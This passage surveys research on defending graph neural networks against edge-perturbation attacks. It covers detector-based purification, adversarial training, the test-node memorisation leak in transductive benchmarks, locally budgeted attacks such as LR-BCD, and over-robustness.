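*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) compares GOOD-AT with the paper's own purifier, GPR-GAE, which learns from random changes to the graph instead of attacked edges. Lee and Park generated PR-BCD attacks against an undefended GCN, with a budget equal to half of the test nodes' links, and then used them on GOOD-AT. GOOD-AT's accuracy under attack was 56.6% on Citeseer and 68.9% on PubMed, while the GCN's fell to about 25% on both. On clean graphs,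 GOOD-AT lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 68.1% on Citeseer and from 75.1% to 73.0% on PubMed. The threshold for deleting edges may explain part of this loss. Lee and Park followed the published code and used 0.1, so a score just above 0.1 from one detector was enough to delete an edge. Li and colleagues describe tuning the threshold between 0.2 and 0.9. On the arXiv graph, GOOD-AT ran out of memory because PGD, which supplies its training examples, needs too much memory for a graph of that size.

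Li and colleagues attacked the detectors directly, using two variants of PGD with full access to them. The first ran PGD as usual, but when drawing the final edges it discarded any that a detector would flag and kept drawing until it had used up its budget. On Cora with 15% of edges changed, GOOD-AT's accuracy was 81.6% under ordinary PGD and 76.5% under this variant. The 81.6% does not match the 76.8% in the test with twenty detectors, and the reason is unclear. The second variant added the detectors' scores to the loss that PGD optimises, and lowered accuracy to 78.6%. The undefended GCN's accuracy under ordinary PGD was 66.4%.

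They also found that the edges that got past the detectors did little damage to an undefended GCN. From this they hypothesised a trade-off, in which an attack can be damaging or hard to detect but not fully both. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The first variant looks for the most damaging edges without regard to the detectors and filters them only at the end, so it never searches for the most damaging edges that would pass. The second takes the detectors into account as it searches, but it was the weaker of the two. A better search could well bring the accuracy below 76.5%.

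GOOD-AT needs a clean graph to train on, so it cannot defend against poisoning. Li and colleagues used a separate defence for poisoning, based on where attacks add edges. On clean Cora, 81% of edges join two test nodes. Fewer than 1% of the edges added by a 5% Metattack did so, and nearly all the others linked a training node to a test node. The defence cuts the links between training and test nodes and trains the GNN on the test nodes instead, using the most confident predictions of a features-only classifier as labels. An attacker can get around this by spreading the changes evenly, but that weakens the attack. With 20% of edges changed, an undefended GCN had 66.8% accuracy under an evenly spread Metattack and 60.3% under the usual one.

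### Reusing one detector on other graphs

GOOD-AT must generate new attacks and train new detectors for every graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* introduces ProGAP, which pretrains a single detector on one large graph and transfers it to others. The training examples again come from PGD. One part of the detector scores an edge from a GCN's outputs and the raw features, much as in GOOD-AT, and another computes the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes the edge connects. A learned weight combines the two scores.

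The detector then stays frozen. For each new graph, ProGAP learns two "prompts", lists of numbers that it adds to the features of vulnerable nodes before the detector scores their edges. One prompt is for nodes in poorly connected parts of the graph, and the other is for nodes in parts where neighbours have little in common. ProGAP deletes the edges with suspicious scores, trains a classifier on the remaining graph, and uses the classification loss to adjust both the classifier and the prompts. It therefore uses both kinds of signal, attacked examples to train the detector and labels to adapt to each new graph.

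The tests covered 28 settings, four of them without an attack. The others used Metattack, GraD or a heuristic attack, with a budget of 25% or 50%. The best version of ProGAP came first in 22 of the 28 settings. After Metattack changed half the edges of Cora-ML, the GCN had 38.9% accuracy and the best rival defence had 72.8%. ProGAP reached 77.3% with a detector from PubMed and 74.3% with one from Photo, a graph of product sales. Adapting ProGAP to PubMed took 10.1 seconds in total, compared with 169.5 seconds for SVD-GCN.

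Most of the benefit comes from the detector. On Cora with 25% of edges changed, removing either of the detector's two parts lowered accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, while removing either prompt lowered it by 2 to 7. Testing the detector pretrained on PubMed on PubMed itself involves no transfer. With the detector pretrained on Photo, ProGAP's lead over SVD-GCN on PubMed under the 50% Metattack was less than one point (82.0% against 81.2%). GPR-GAE, one of the rival methods, may also have been at a disadvantage, since its reported accuracy on clean Cora is 66.1%, whereas Lee and Park measured about 79% for it with a GCN on a different split of the data.

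ProGAP also did better than the other defences under attacks that the paper calls adaptive, scoring 71.5% on Cora in the evasion test, compared with 59.0% for the GCN. But the paper gives no budget for these attacks and describes them as targeting "classical defenses", so it is unclear whether the attacks searched for edges that ProGAP's own detector would miss.

### When an attack chooses different edges

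All three methods rely on false edges resembling the ones they were built or trained for. ProGNN builds this assumption into its loss by penalising high rank and dissimilar features between connected nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can add the same penalty terms to the attack's loss to look for damaging edges that incur little penalty.

Detectors trained on examples have no such list for an attacker to copy, but their examples all come from PGD. Li and colleagues therefore tested GOOD-AT on two attacks it had not trained on, PR-BCD and the related greedy attack GR-BCD. With 15% of edges changed on Cora, accuracy was 82.0% and 83.2% respectively, no worse than under PGD. They suggest that different attacks produce similar edges because there are far fewer ways to change a graph than an image. However, both attacks are closely related to PGD and follow the same kind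 of gradient. Attacks can differ considerably in Li and colleagues' own poisoning data, where, with a 5% budget, PGD put 29% of its edges between two training nodes and Metattack only 5%. The detectors do not use this information, so the difference need not make them fail, but it is evidence against the idea that all attacks produce similar edges.

ProGAP's results are better evidence of generalisation, since a detector trained on PGD edges from one graph still worked against three other attacks on different graphs. But these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. A search that uses no gradients, such as the evolutionary attack EvA, would be a harder test.

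GOOD-AT and ProGAP score only the edges that are present, so they cannot restore a genuine edge that an attacker has deleted. ProGNN can in principle, because $S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes. Being unable to restore deleted edges matters less than it might, because the known attacks mostly insert edges.

A model can also learn to repair a graph without examples of attacks. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the attacked graph in steps and then removes it with a trained network. On Cora, under three attacks, accuracy rose with the number of steps and then levelled off. With few steps, there was probably too little noise to obscure the false edges. The approach still needs the genuine structure to survive enough noise to remove the attack, which is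 less likely when the attacker has picked edges that fit in well with the rest of the graph.

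## How does adversarial training work on graphs, and why did its early results mislead?

Unlike preprocessing, which changes the graph but not the classifier, adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked versions of the graph so that it still predicts well when some edges are false. The method comes from image classification, where it is one of the few defences that have remained effective. The first studies on graphs also reported gains, but most of the gain came from information about the test nodes that had leaked into training.

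### Attacking and updating in turn

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that do best against the worst graph within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{A'\,:\,\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes, and $\ell$ is the loss on one node. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever graph that attack produces. Nobody can solve either part exactly, so the training alternates between them:

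1. Hold the parameters $\theta$ fixed and run a gradient attack such as PGD on the clean graph, which gives an attacked graph $A'$.
2. Compute the loss of the labelled nodes on $A'$, using their true labels, and take one gradient step on $\theta$ to lower it.
3. Discard $A'$, go back to the clean graph and attack the updated model.

Gosch and colleagues train without attacks for the first ten rounds, which makes training more stable, and then use 20 steps for each attack. They also attack the validation nodes (labelled nodes set aside for choosing which parameters to keep) and keep the parameters with the lowest loss under attack.

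A toy model shows what the update can achieve. Suppose the model scores a node as $a$ times its own score plus $1-a$ times the mean score of its neighbours, and training sets $a$. A +1 node with two +1 neighbours scores 1 whatever $a$ is, so ordinary training on this node doesn't favour any value of $a$. An attack then adds links to three −1 nodes, which lowers the neighbours' mean to −1/5. With $a = 0.1$, the node scores −0.08 and the model misclassifies it. The update raises $a$ because a larger $a$ raises the node's score on the attacked graph, and the prediction is correct again once $a$ exceeds 1/6.

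Raising $a$ has a price, though. If a +1 node has a misleading score of −1 but two +1 neighbours, the model classifies it correctly only while $a$ is below 1/2. So adversarial training has to balance resistance to false edges against the use of genuine ones. (A GCN has much less room to adjust than this toy model, because its formula fixes how much each neighbour counts.)

The order of the minimum and the maximum determines whether the attacker or the defender responds to the other. In adversarial training the attacker responds to fixed parameters, while in poisoning the defender responds to the attack. Xu and colleagues compared the two problems for the same loss and proved that the defender's best worst-case loss is at least as high in adversarial training as in poisoning, because in adversarial training the attacker can tailor the changes to known parameters.

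### Why edges are awkward to train on

An attack on an image can change every pixel by a tiny amount, and gradients describe such changes well. A graph's edge, however, is either present or absent, so PGD works with fractional edges and samples whole ones only at the end. Xu and colleagues' training algorithm omits this last step, so their model trains on graphs with fractional edges but is tested on graphs with whole ones.

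The number of possible edges also makes training slow, since the attack needs a gradient for every pair of nodes at each step. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 training rounds with 20 attack steps in each, while ordinary training needed about 200 rounds and no attacks, so their method required roughly a hundred times as many gradient computations. Memory is the harder limit on larger graphs. Gosch and colleagues estimate that the same method would need several terabytes on the arXiv graph. PR-BCD later removed this memory limit.

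The inner attack only approximates the search for the most harmful graph. If PGD misses that graph, the model never trains on it, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model will withstand attacks that search differently.

### The first reported gains

Xu and colleagues tested their defence on Cora, with 140 labelled nodes, and Citeseer, with 120, using 1,000 test nodes for each. They doubled the size of the GCN's hidden layer from 16 to 32 to give the model more capacity for the harder task. When PGD changed 5% of the edges, adversarial training raised accuracy from 72.0% to 78.0% on Cora and from 64.0% to 67.8% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary GCN's. The defence also helped against a greedy attack and against PGD with a different loss.

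They then varied the budget on Cora, both in training and in the attack. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary GCN in the first column of figures.

| Edges changed by the attack | No adversarial training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 15% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| 5% | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 73.5 |
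| 10% | 67.3 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| 20% | 59.8 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

Each model does best against attacks at the budget it trained for. The one trained at 5% gained 5.9 points under a 5% attack but only 0.6 under a 10% attack. So a defender would have to guess the attacker's budget fairly well, and guessing too high lowers accuracy on the clean graph. Xu and colleagues suggested training at 10% as a compromise.

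The attacks targeted the adversarially trained model itself, with full access to it, which was a harder test than most preprocessing defences had faced at the time. The results were still misleading because of what the model had been able to learn before the attack.

### Perturbing features, embeddings or weights instead

Edges are discrete, which makes them awkward to perturb, so many researchers have trained on changes to something continuous. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, use gradients to perturb the node features during training. Their method, FLAG, gives the model more varied data, mainly to improve its ordinary performance. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) also deals with feature changes, but its training method is designed for robustness and uses unlabelled nodes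 as well as labelled ones.

Adversarial training can also perturb the numbers inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, describes latent adversarial training, which perturbs the output of the first hidden layer. That output is continuous and already combines the features with the edges, so changing it could stand in for changing either. Other methods perturb the network's weights to find values where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little.

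Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, treat all of these as one family. For a layer without its final nonlinearity, an edge change $\Delta_A$ gives

$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW,$$

so its effect equals that of adding $\Delta_H = \Delta_A XW$ to the layer's output, the embedding. Changes to the features or the weights work out the same way. They conclude that perturbing the embeddings directly covers the other three cases, and call their method PerturbEmbedding. It comes in two versions. One adds random noise, and in the other a small generator network learns to produce harmful perturbations, which is faster than running an attack of many steps.

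The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that training on embedding changes protects against false edges. Both versions of PerturbEmbedding limit the size of $\Delta_H$. A single new link adds all of another node's transformed features, which is a large change for a node with few neighbours, so the training covers it only if the limit is large enough. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019) argued in *GraphDefense* that adversarial training on features is equivalent to training on edges when the perturbation is small, and the same reservation applies there. Yang and colleagues also compare their method with edge perturbations that only delete edges, whereas the known attacks mostly insert them.

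Most of their results concern accuracy on clean graphs. With a GCN, adversarial training raised accuracy from 50.7% to 56.5% on Squirrel, a heterophilic graph, and from 87.3% to 87.8% on Cora. But across 21 combinations of model and dataset, random noise did better in 11 and adversarial perturbation in 10. The benefit therefore probably comes from less overfitting and has little to do with resisting an attacker. They also tested Metattack and PGD, but only with 5% of edges changed.

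Their comparison also includes the edge-based training of Xu and colleagues, which did slightly better than an ordinary GCN on clean Cora (87.8% against 87.3%). But it lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 39.0% on Squirrel, and from 82.1% to 72.4% on Penn94, a student friendship network. The loss of accuracy is small on clean citation graphs, but evidently not on every kind of graph.

### Pseudo-labels and the leak

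The objective at the start of this section has a practical weakness when labels are scarce. On Cora it covers 140 nodes, about 5% of the graph, and places no demands on the predictions for the rest. A standard remedy is self-training. The defender first trains an ordinary GNN, $f_{\theta'}$, on the labelled nodes, and uses it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. These predictions are pseudo-labels. A second GNN then starts from random parameters and trains on all $n$ nodes:

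$$\min_\theta \max_{A'} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i, f_{\theta'}(A,X)_i\big) \right\}.$$

The second sum trains the new model to give the same answers on the attacked graph as the first model gave on the clean one. According to Gosch and colleagues, the training in Xu and colleagues' experiments included this step, although the 2019 paper's description of the defence omits it.

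This is harmless in an inductive setting, but in a transductive one the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. The first model therefore assigns each test node a pseudo-label based on its genuine neighbours. The second model is trained on these pseudo-labels. It never receives the true test labels, but it learns predictions made from the clean graph for the same nodes that the attacker will later target.

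### Perfect robustness by memory

Gosch and colleagues showed that pseudo-labels are only part of the problem. In a transductive evasion test, the defender has the clean graph during training, including the test nodes, and the graph at test time differs from it only by the attacker's changes. So the defender can store the clean graph. Given any GNN $f_\theta$, let $\tilde f_\theta$ be the same network with one extra step that replaces the test-time graph with the stored one.

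Let $L(f)$ be the number of test nodes that a model gets wrong on the clean graph, and $L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the number it gets wrong under the worst attack within the budget. Proposition 1 states that

$$L(f_\theta) = L(\tilde f_\theta) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta).$$

The first equality holds because the replacement changes nothing on the clean graph. The second holds because $\tilde f_\theta$ gives the same predictions whatever the attacker does. A GCN with 82% accuracy on clean Cora therefore becomes a model that keeps that accuracy under every possible attack, without any adversarial training.

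Proposition 2 adds that no other solution is better. Suppose $\theta^*$ minimises the clean error $L$. An attacker may always choose to change nothing, so $L(f_\theta) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Therefore

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = L(f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

The model with the stored graph does at least as well under attack as the best that adversarial training could ever find. (The proposition assumes parameters that minimise the error on the test nodes, and a real defender can only approximate these without the test labels. Proposition 1 needs no such assumption.)

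The propositions are about the test, so they matter even though nobody builds a defence like this and GNNs trained in the normal way do not keep a copy of the graph. If a model can get a perfect score without learning anything about false edges, a good score is weak evidence that it has learned something about them. Experiments were needed to show how far real models had relied on memorising the graph.

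### Separating self-training from adversarial training

Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training alone, with self-training alone, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with 10% of edges changed. Self-training accounted for most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly more, and adversarial training on its own could make the GCN less robust than normal training did. The pattern held for other architectures, for a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

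Xu and colleagues measured real gains but explained them incorrectly. A model that has learned an answer for each test node from the clean graph will tend to keep giving that answer when some edges change, even if it has never trained on an attack.

The second experiment pushed this to its limit with GPRGNN, a more flexible architecture. It first passes each node's features through an ordinary neural network that uses no edges, which gives a matrix $H$. It then mixes in the neighbourhood at different distances:

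$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat A^k H\right).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and the coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets how much the model relies on information from $k$ steps away. The model learns these coefficients during training, as it learned $a$ in the toy model. If $\gamma_0$ is 1 and the others are 0, the output doesn't depend on the edges, so no edge attack can change it.

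Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Cora with pseudo-labels and an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contains. The trained model had 82.0% accuracy on the clean graph. When the test attack had the same budget, accuracy was 81.7% under PGD, 81.4% under PR-BCD and 80.6% under the most damaging of the four attacks they tried. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.0% at worst. A GCN with the same adversarial training lost accuracy rapidly as the attack budget grew.

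They explain this as memorisation. With so many false edges in training, the model did best by ignoring the graph and learning which pseudo-label goes with which node's features. That was enough because the test nodes and their features were all present in training. The accuracy supports this explanation. In Jin and colleagues' tests of ProGNN, a network that used only the features of Cora's nodes reached 62.1%. The splits differ, but a model that hardly uses the edges could not be expected to reach 82% from the features and a few labels alone, so the extra accuracy must come from the first model's predictions on the clean graph.

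### New nodes for evasion, old nodes for poisoning

For inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues define the goal as low expected error on the graphs that could arrive after training, once an attacker has changed each one. A stored copy of the training graph no longer achieves this, because it does not include new nodes, such as a paper published a year later. Replacing the incoming graph with the old one would remove that paper's genuine citations along with the false ones. Pseudo-labels don't help directly, since the first model never produced one for this paper.

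A model can still learn to ignore edges in this setting, but doing so now lowers its clean accuracy because it must classify new papers from their words alone.

Remembering the training graph still helps a defender in the inductive setting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that the defender can easily undo changes between two training nodes, because the genuine links between them are on record. Their attack, EvA, therefore restricts its changes mainly to edges with at least one end at a node under attack. A fair inductive test needs a similar restriction, or the attacker will use part of its budget on changes that a simple lookup would reverse.

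The inductive setting is also more realistic for evasion. Evasion becomes a threat when the graph also changes for ordinary reasons, such as new papers or new accounts, and the defender can't tell which changes are malicious.

Transductive benchmarks do not have this problem when they test poisoning, because the defender never has a clean copy of the graph to store. A model that memorises the training graph also memorises its false edges, and any pseudo-labels come from a model already trained on those edges. This is a good reason to test evasion inductively and poisoning transductively, as Mujkanovic and colleagues do.

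Gosch and colleagues list eight previous studies of adversarial training, including two with Xu as first author. All eight were transductive, and seven tested only evasion. Later studies have used both settings. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adopted the inductive setting for their main results. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) studies models that output a set of likely classes instead of one. It agrees that the transductive setting is flawed and that many robust GNNs exploit it, but still uses that setting because in the inductive one the attacked nodes also distort the data its method needs for calibration.

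Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests both kinds of attack transductively. They train a model on the clean graph, attack one node, and record the model's prediction before and after retraining on the attacked graph. Training on the clean graph first probably matters little for an ordinary GCN, since it learns no pseudo-labels for the test nodes. On Cora, retraining raised the success rates of their six optimised attacks by less than five percentage points, to between 29% and 33%. For a defence that trains on pseudo-labels from the clean graph, the results without retraining could greatly overstate its robustness.

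## What made adversarial training effective against edge changes?

Gosch and colleagues then tested adversarial training in the inductive setting, where a model can't do well by remembering the test nodes. A GCN still gained little from it. Results improved when the researchers changed both the architecture and the limits on the attack used in training.

### A model that can learn to rely less on edges

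In a GCN layer, a node's own features count for roughly as much as those of one neighbour. A paper with two links gets about a third of its new representation from its own words, and if an attacker adds three false links, that share falls to about a sixth. Training can't prevent this, because the weights $W$ transform every node's features in the same way and don't change the shares.

Gosch and colleagues replaced the GCN with models that learn these shares, an approach called learnable diffusion. One of them is GPRGNN, the architecture that had memorised Cora's pseudo-labels in the transductive test. Its output is based on the sum $\sum_k \gamma_k \hat A^k H$, where $H$ depends only on the nodes' own features and $k$, the distance in steps, goes up to ten here. Training can make the model rely less on neighbours by raising $\gamma_0$, just as it raised $a$ in the toy model. A GCN layer's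 coefficients are fixed at $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$, up to scaling, so training cannot shift weight to $\gamma_0$. APPNP, another common GNN, uses all the distances, but its coefficients are also fixed, with $\gamma_0 = 0.1$ in these experiments.

GPRGNN uses the same coefficients for every node, so it cannot single out a false edge the way a filter can. Training can only find coefficients that work well on average against the attacks it includes.

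The second model, ChebNetII, builds its sum from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers. The first two are $T_0 = I$ and $T_1 = L$, where $L$ is a normalised adjacency matrix, and the rest follow $T_k = 2L\,T_{k-1} - T_{k-2}$, so $T_2 = 2L^2 - I$. Any weighted sum of these polynomials is also a weighted sum of powers of $L$, so ChebNetII can represent much the same sums as GPRGNN, though training may reach different coefficients.

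### A limit for each node

Earlier adversarial training limited only the total number of changed edges. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows about 400 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges. Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD against a GCN with larger budgets, 10% and 25%, and found that many of the nodes whose predicted class changed had gained more false edges than they had real ones. Attacks on single nodes usually limit the number of changes to about the target's degree.

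They therefore gave every node its own budget, in addition to the global one. A node with $d$ links can take part in at most $d/2$ changes, rounded down, or $d/4$ on the arXiv graph. Each change counts against both of its endpoints. Under the $d/2$ limit, a node with two or three links can take part in only one change. A node with a single link can take part in none, although an attacker can still affect it by changing its neighbour's links.

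These limits complicate the attack. After each gradient step, PR-BCD has to bring the values of all the candidate flips back within the budget, which is easy with one global limit. With a separate limit for every node, finding the closest permitted values is a hard problem. The new attack, LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Sort the candidate flips by value, from highest to lowest.
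2. Accept a flip if the global budget and the budgets of both endpoints have room for it, and subtract it from all three.
3. Otherwise skip it, and stop when the global budget runs out.

During the search, a flip uses up only its current fractional value. At the end, the attack applies the same rule but counts each flip as one whole change.

For example, nodes A, B, C and D have four, two, six and three links, so their limits are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The global budget is 3.

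| Flip | Value | Decision | Global budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.90 | accept | 2 |
| B–C | 0.80 | skip, B is at its limit | 2 |
| A–C | 0.70 | accept | 1 |
| A–D | 0.65 | skip, A is at its limit | 1 |
| C–D | 0.50 | accept | 0 |

With only the global limit, the attack would have taken the first three flips and changed two edges at B, which has only two links. The greedy rule does not always find the best set. Here B–C, A–C and A–D also stay within every limit, and their values add up to 2.15, compared with 2.10 for the chosen set. On Cora-ML, LR-BCD without its local limits was about as strong as PR-BCD, so greedy selection seems to weaken the attack little, at least when the local limits are off. As with PR-BCD, LR-BCD's memory use depends on the size of the candidate block.

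### Results on new nodes

For the smaller citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues labelled 20 nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. The training graph excluded the validation and test nodes. The remaining nodes had no labels, so the models trained on pseudo-labels for them.

The attack used in training had a 20% budget. At test time, each trained model was attacked directly, with the budget set as a percentage of the test nodes' edges. On Cora-ML, which has about 281 test nodes, a 25% budget allows roughly 200 edge changes. All results are averages over three splits.

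They compared their models with Soft Median GDC, a version of Geisler and colleagues' robust aggregation that first replaces each node's links with weighted links to up to 64 nearby nodes. When LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges on Citeseer, the GCN had 45.3% accuracy, Soft Median GDC 61.5% and the adversarially trained GPRGNN 70.1%. GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph was 73.7%, so the attack cost it less than four points. (The accuracy that a certificate could guarantee rose as well.)

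The adversarially trained models also used self-training, so comparing them with an ordinary GCN mixes the effects of several changes. The table separates these effects, showing accuracy in percent under LR-BCD with a 25% budget. "Both" means self-training together with adversarial training on LR-BCD attacks.

| | GCN | GCN, self-training | GCN, both | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, both |
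|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 52.8 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

Adversarial training added 2.4 to 12.9 points to a self-trained GPRGNN, but only 1.0 to 3.6 points to a self-trained GCN. GPRGNN gained more on all four graphs, which is good evidence that the GCN's fixed shares had limited the gains from adversarial training. Some of the individual differences are uncertain because the results come from three splits, with standard errors of several points.

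Self-training accounts for much of the improvement even without a leak. On Citeseer it added 12.9 points to GPRGNN, twice as much as adversarial training did. Soft Median GDC, an older defence, had no self-training, and a self-trained GPRGNN without adversarial training was already slightly ahead of it on Citeseer and level with it on Cora-ML, at 65.5%. Adversarial training therefore explains only part of the lead over Soft Median GDC.

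The experiments also included GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not make GAT more robust than a GCN. Their Citeseer figures support this for LR-BCD, where GAT reached 53.7% and the GCN 56.2% after training on that attack. The figures for PR-BCD suggest the opposite, with 59.8% for GAT and 43.8% for the GCN after training on that attack.

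However, the 59.8% is too high. The same GAT had only 55.6% accuracy under LR-BCD, and PR-BCD can make every change that LR-BCD can, so PR-BCD must have missed a stronger attack. Even 55.6% is well above the GCN's result, so GAT's flexibility probably helps when an attacker can add many false links to one node.

On Squirrel, the heterophilic Wikipedia graph, adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph from 40.0% to 37.8%, while a GCN reached 42.0%. After LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was the most accurate at 33.8%, compared with 28.4% for the normally trained one and 15.8% for the GCN. Yang and colleagues had found a much larger loss of clean accuracy on Squirrel, almost 12 points, when they trained a GCN on edge attacks. The two studies prepared the graph differently, but a model that can adjust its coefficients, as GPRGNN can, may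 well lose less.

The arXiv graph tested whether the method scales. Adversarial training with LR-BCD needed less than 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per epoch, so even the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take little more than eight hours. The gains in accuracy were small, though. Training with a 5% budget changed GPRGNN's accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy on arXiv (%) | Clean | LR-BCD, 1% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 1% | PR-BCD, 10% |
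|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 71.9 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 64.8 | 50.3 |
| Adversarial training with LR-BCD | 70.9 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 63.8 | 48.4 |

On arXiv, GPRGNN became about a percentage point more accurate under the attack it had trained on and one or two points less accurate under the other attack. APPNP, which has fixed coefficients, gained more. Its accuracy under a 10% LR-BCD attack rose from 48.4% to 54.0%, slightly above GPRGNN's. So the advantage that learnable diffusion had on the small graphs did not carry over to large budgets on arXiv. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is the reason. Self-training could not help either, because all the training nodes in arXiv have labels.

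### How large an attack should the model train on?

GPRGNN's learned coefficients depend strongly on the limits of the training attack. After training on PR-BCD, which has only a global limit, the model relied mainly on $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, and less on $\gamma_4$, while the odd coefficients were close to zero. A node's information can travel to a neighbour and back in two steps, so the even terms carry much of the node's own information. On a small friendship network from a karate club, this model barely used the links. Gosch and colleagues call such a model very robust but "not a very useful GNN". When they trained GPRGNN with local limits, it still used information from neighbours.

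The difference looks smaller in the accuracy figures. GPRGNN trained without local limits had clean accuracy 2.6 points lower on Cora than GPRGNN trained with them, and at most about one point lower on Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed. Under a 25% LR-BCD attack, the model trained without limits was more accurate on three of the four graphs (76.7% against 74.4% on Cora-ML, for example), even though the other model had trained on LR-BCD.

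Self-training may explain why the model could work largely without edges. The first model uses the edges to assign pseudo-labels to about 2,000 papers. The second can learn from these pseudo-labels which words go with which topic, and those associations also hold for new papers. On these citation graphs, then, the better argument for local limits is that an attack without them may change which label is correct.

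Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* using artificial graphs, for which they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes were linked with probability $p = 0.63\%$ if they were in the same class and $q = 0.15\%$ if they weren't, which roughly matches Cora. The features of each class were scattered around a different average, and a larger distance $K$ between the averages made the features more informative.

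For a new node, the evidence for its original class is approximately

$$\log\frac{P(\text{original class})}{P(\text{other class})} \approx s + (n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}})\log\frac{p}{q},$$

where $s$ is the evidence from its features, and $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ count its links to each class. Each link contributes $\log(0.63/0.15) \approx 1.44$. At $K = 1.5$ the features contribute about 1.1 on average, less than a single link. A typical node with three links to its own class and one to the other has a total of 2 × 1.44 + 1.1, or about 4.0. Three false links reduce this to −0.3, and the other class becomes the more likely one. A perfect classifier that took these links as genuine would then change its answer too.

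The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker linked them to nodes of the other class.

| False links per node | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 14.3 |
| As many as its degree | 60.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 |
| Its degree plus two | 100 | 92.9 | 51.7 |

The last row uses Nettack's usual budget. If real citation graphs behave similarly, some of the damage Nettack does to low-degree nodes reflects a real change in the evidence and would affect any classifier that uses the links.

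Gosch, Sturm and colleagues therefore redefined an adversarial example by comparing the model with the best possible classifier. The two must make the same prediction on the clean graph, and the attack must change the model's prediction but not the best classifier's. They call the opposite case, where only the best classifier's prediction changes, over-robustness.

Over-robustness was measured with a deliberately weak attack, which links a target node to nodes of the other class with similar features. With a budget equal to the target's degree and $K = 0.5$, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under this attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the share under the weak attack to 20.9%.

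A network that ignores the edges is the most over-robust, since no number of links can change its prediction. Adversarial training with only a global limit rewards a model for relying less on the edges. Real graphs have no known best classifier to compare with, but models trained on them also show signs of over-robustness. Among Cora-ML nodes with a single link, the weak attack needed more than ten changes to flip a GCN's prediction for the median node.

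Over-robustness is not always a fault. This work defines a node's "true class" as the one the evidence makes most likely if the links are genuine. But a fraudulent account remains fraudulent however many honest accounts it links to, so a bank would want the classifier to keep its original answer. The definition suits cases where new links give real information about the node, or where the defender can't tell false links from genuine ones. When Gosch, Sturm and colleagues corrected for over-robustness, the ranking of models under strong attacks stayed the same.

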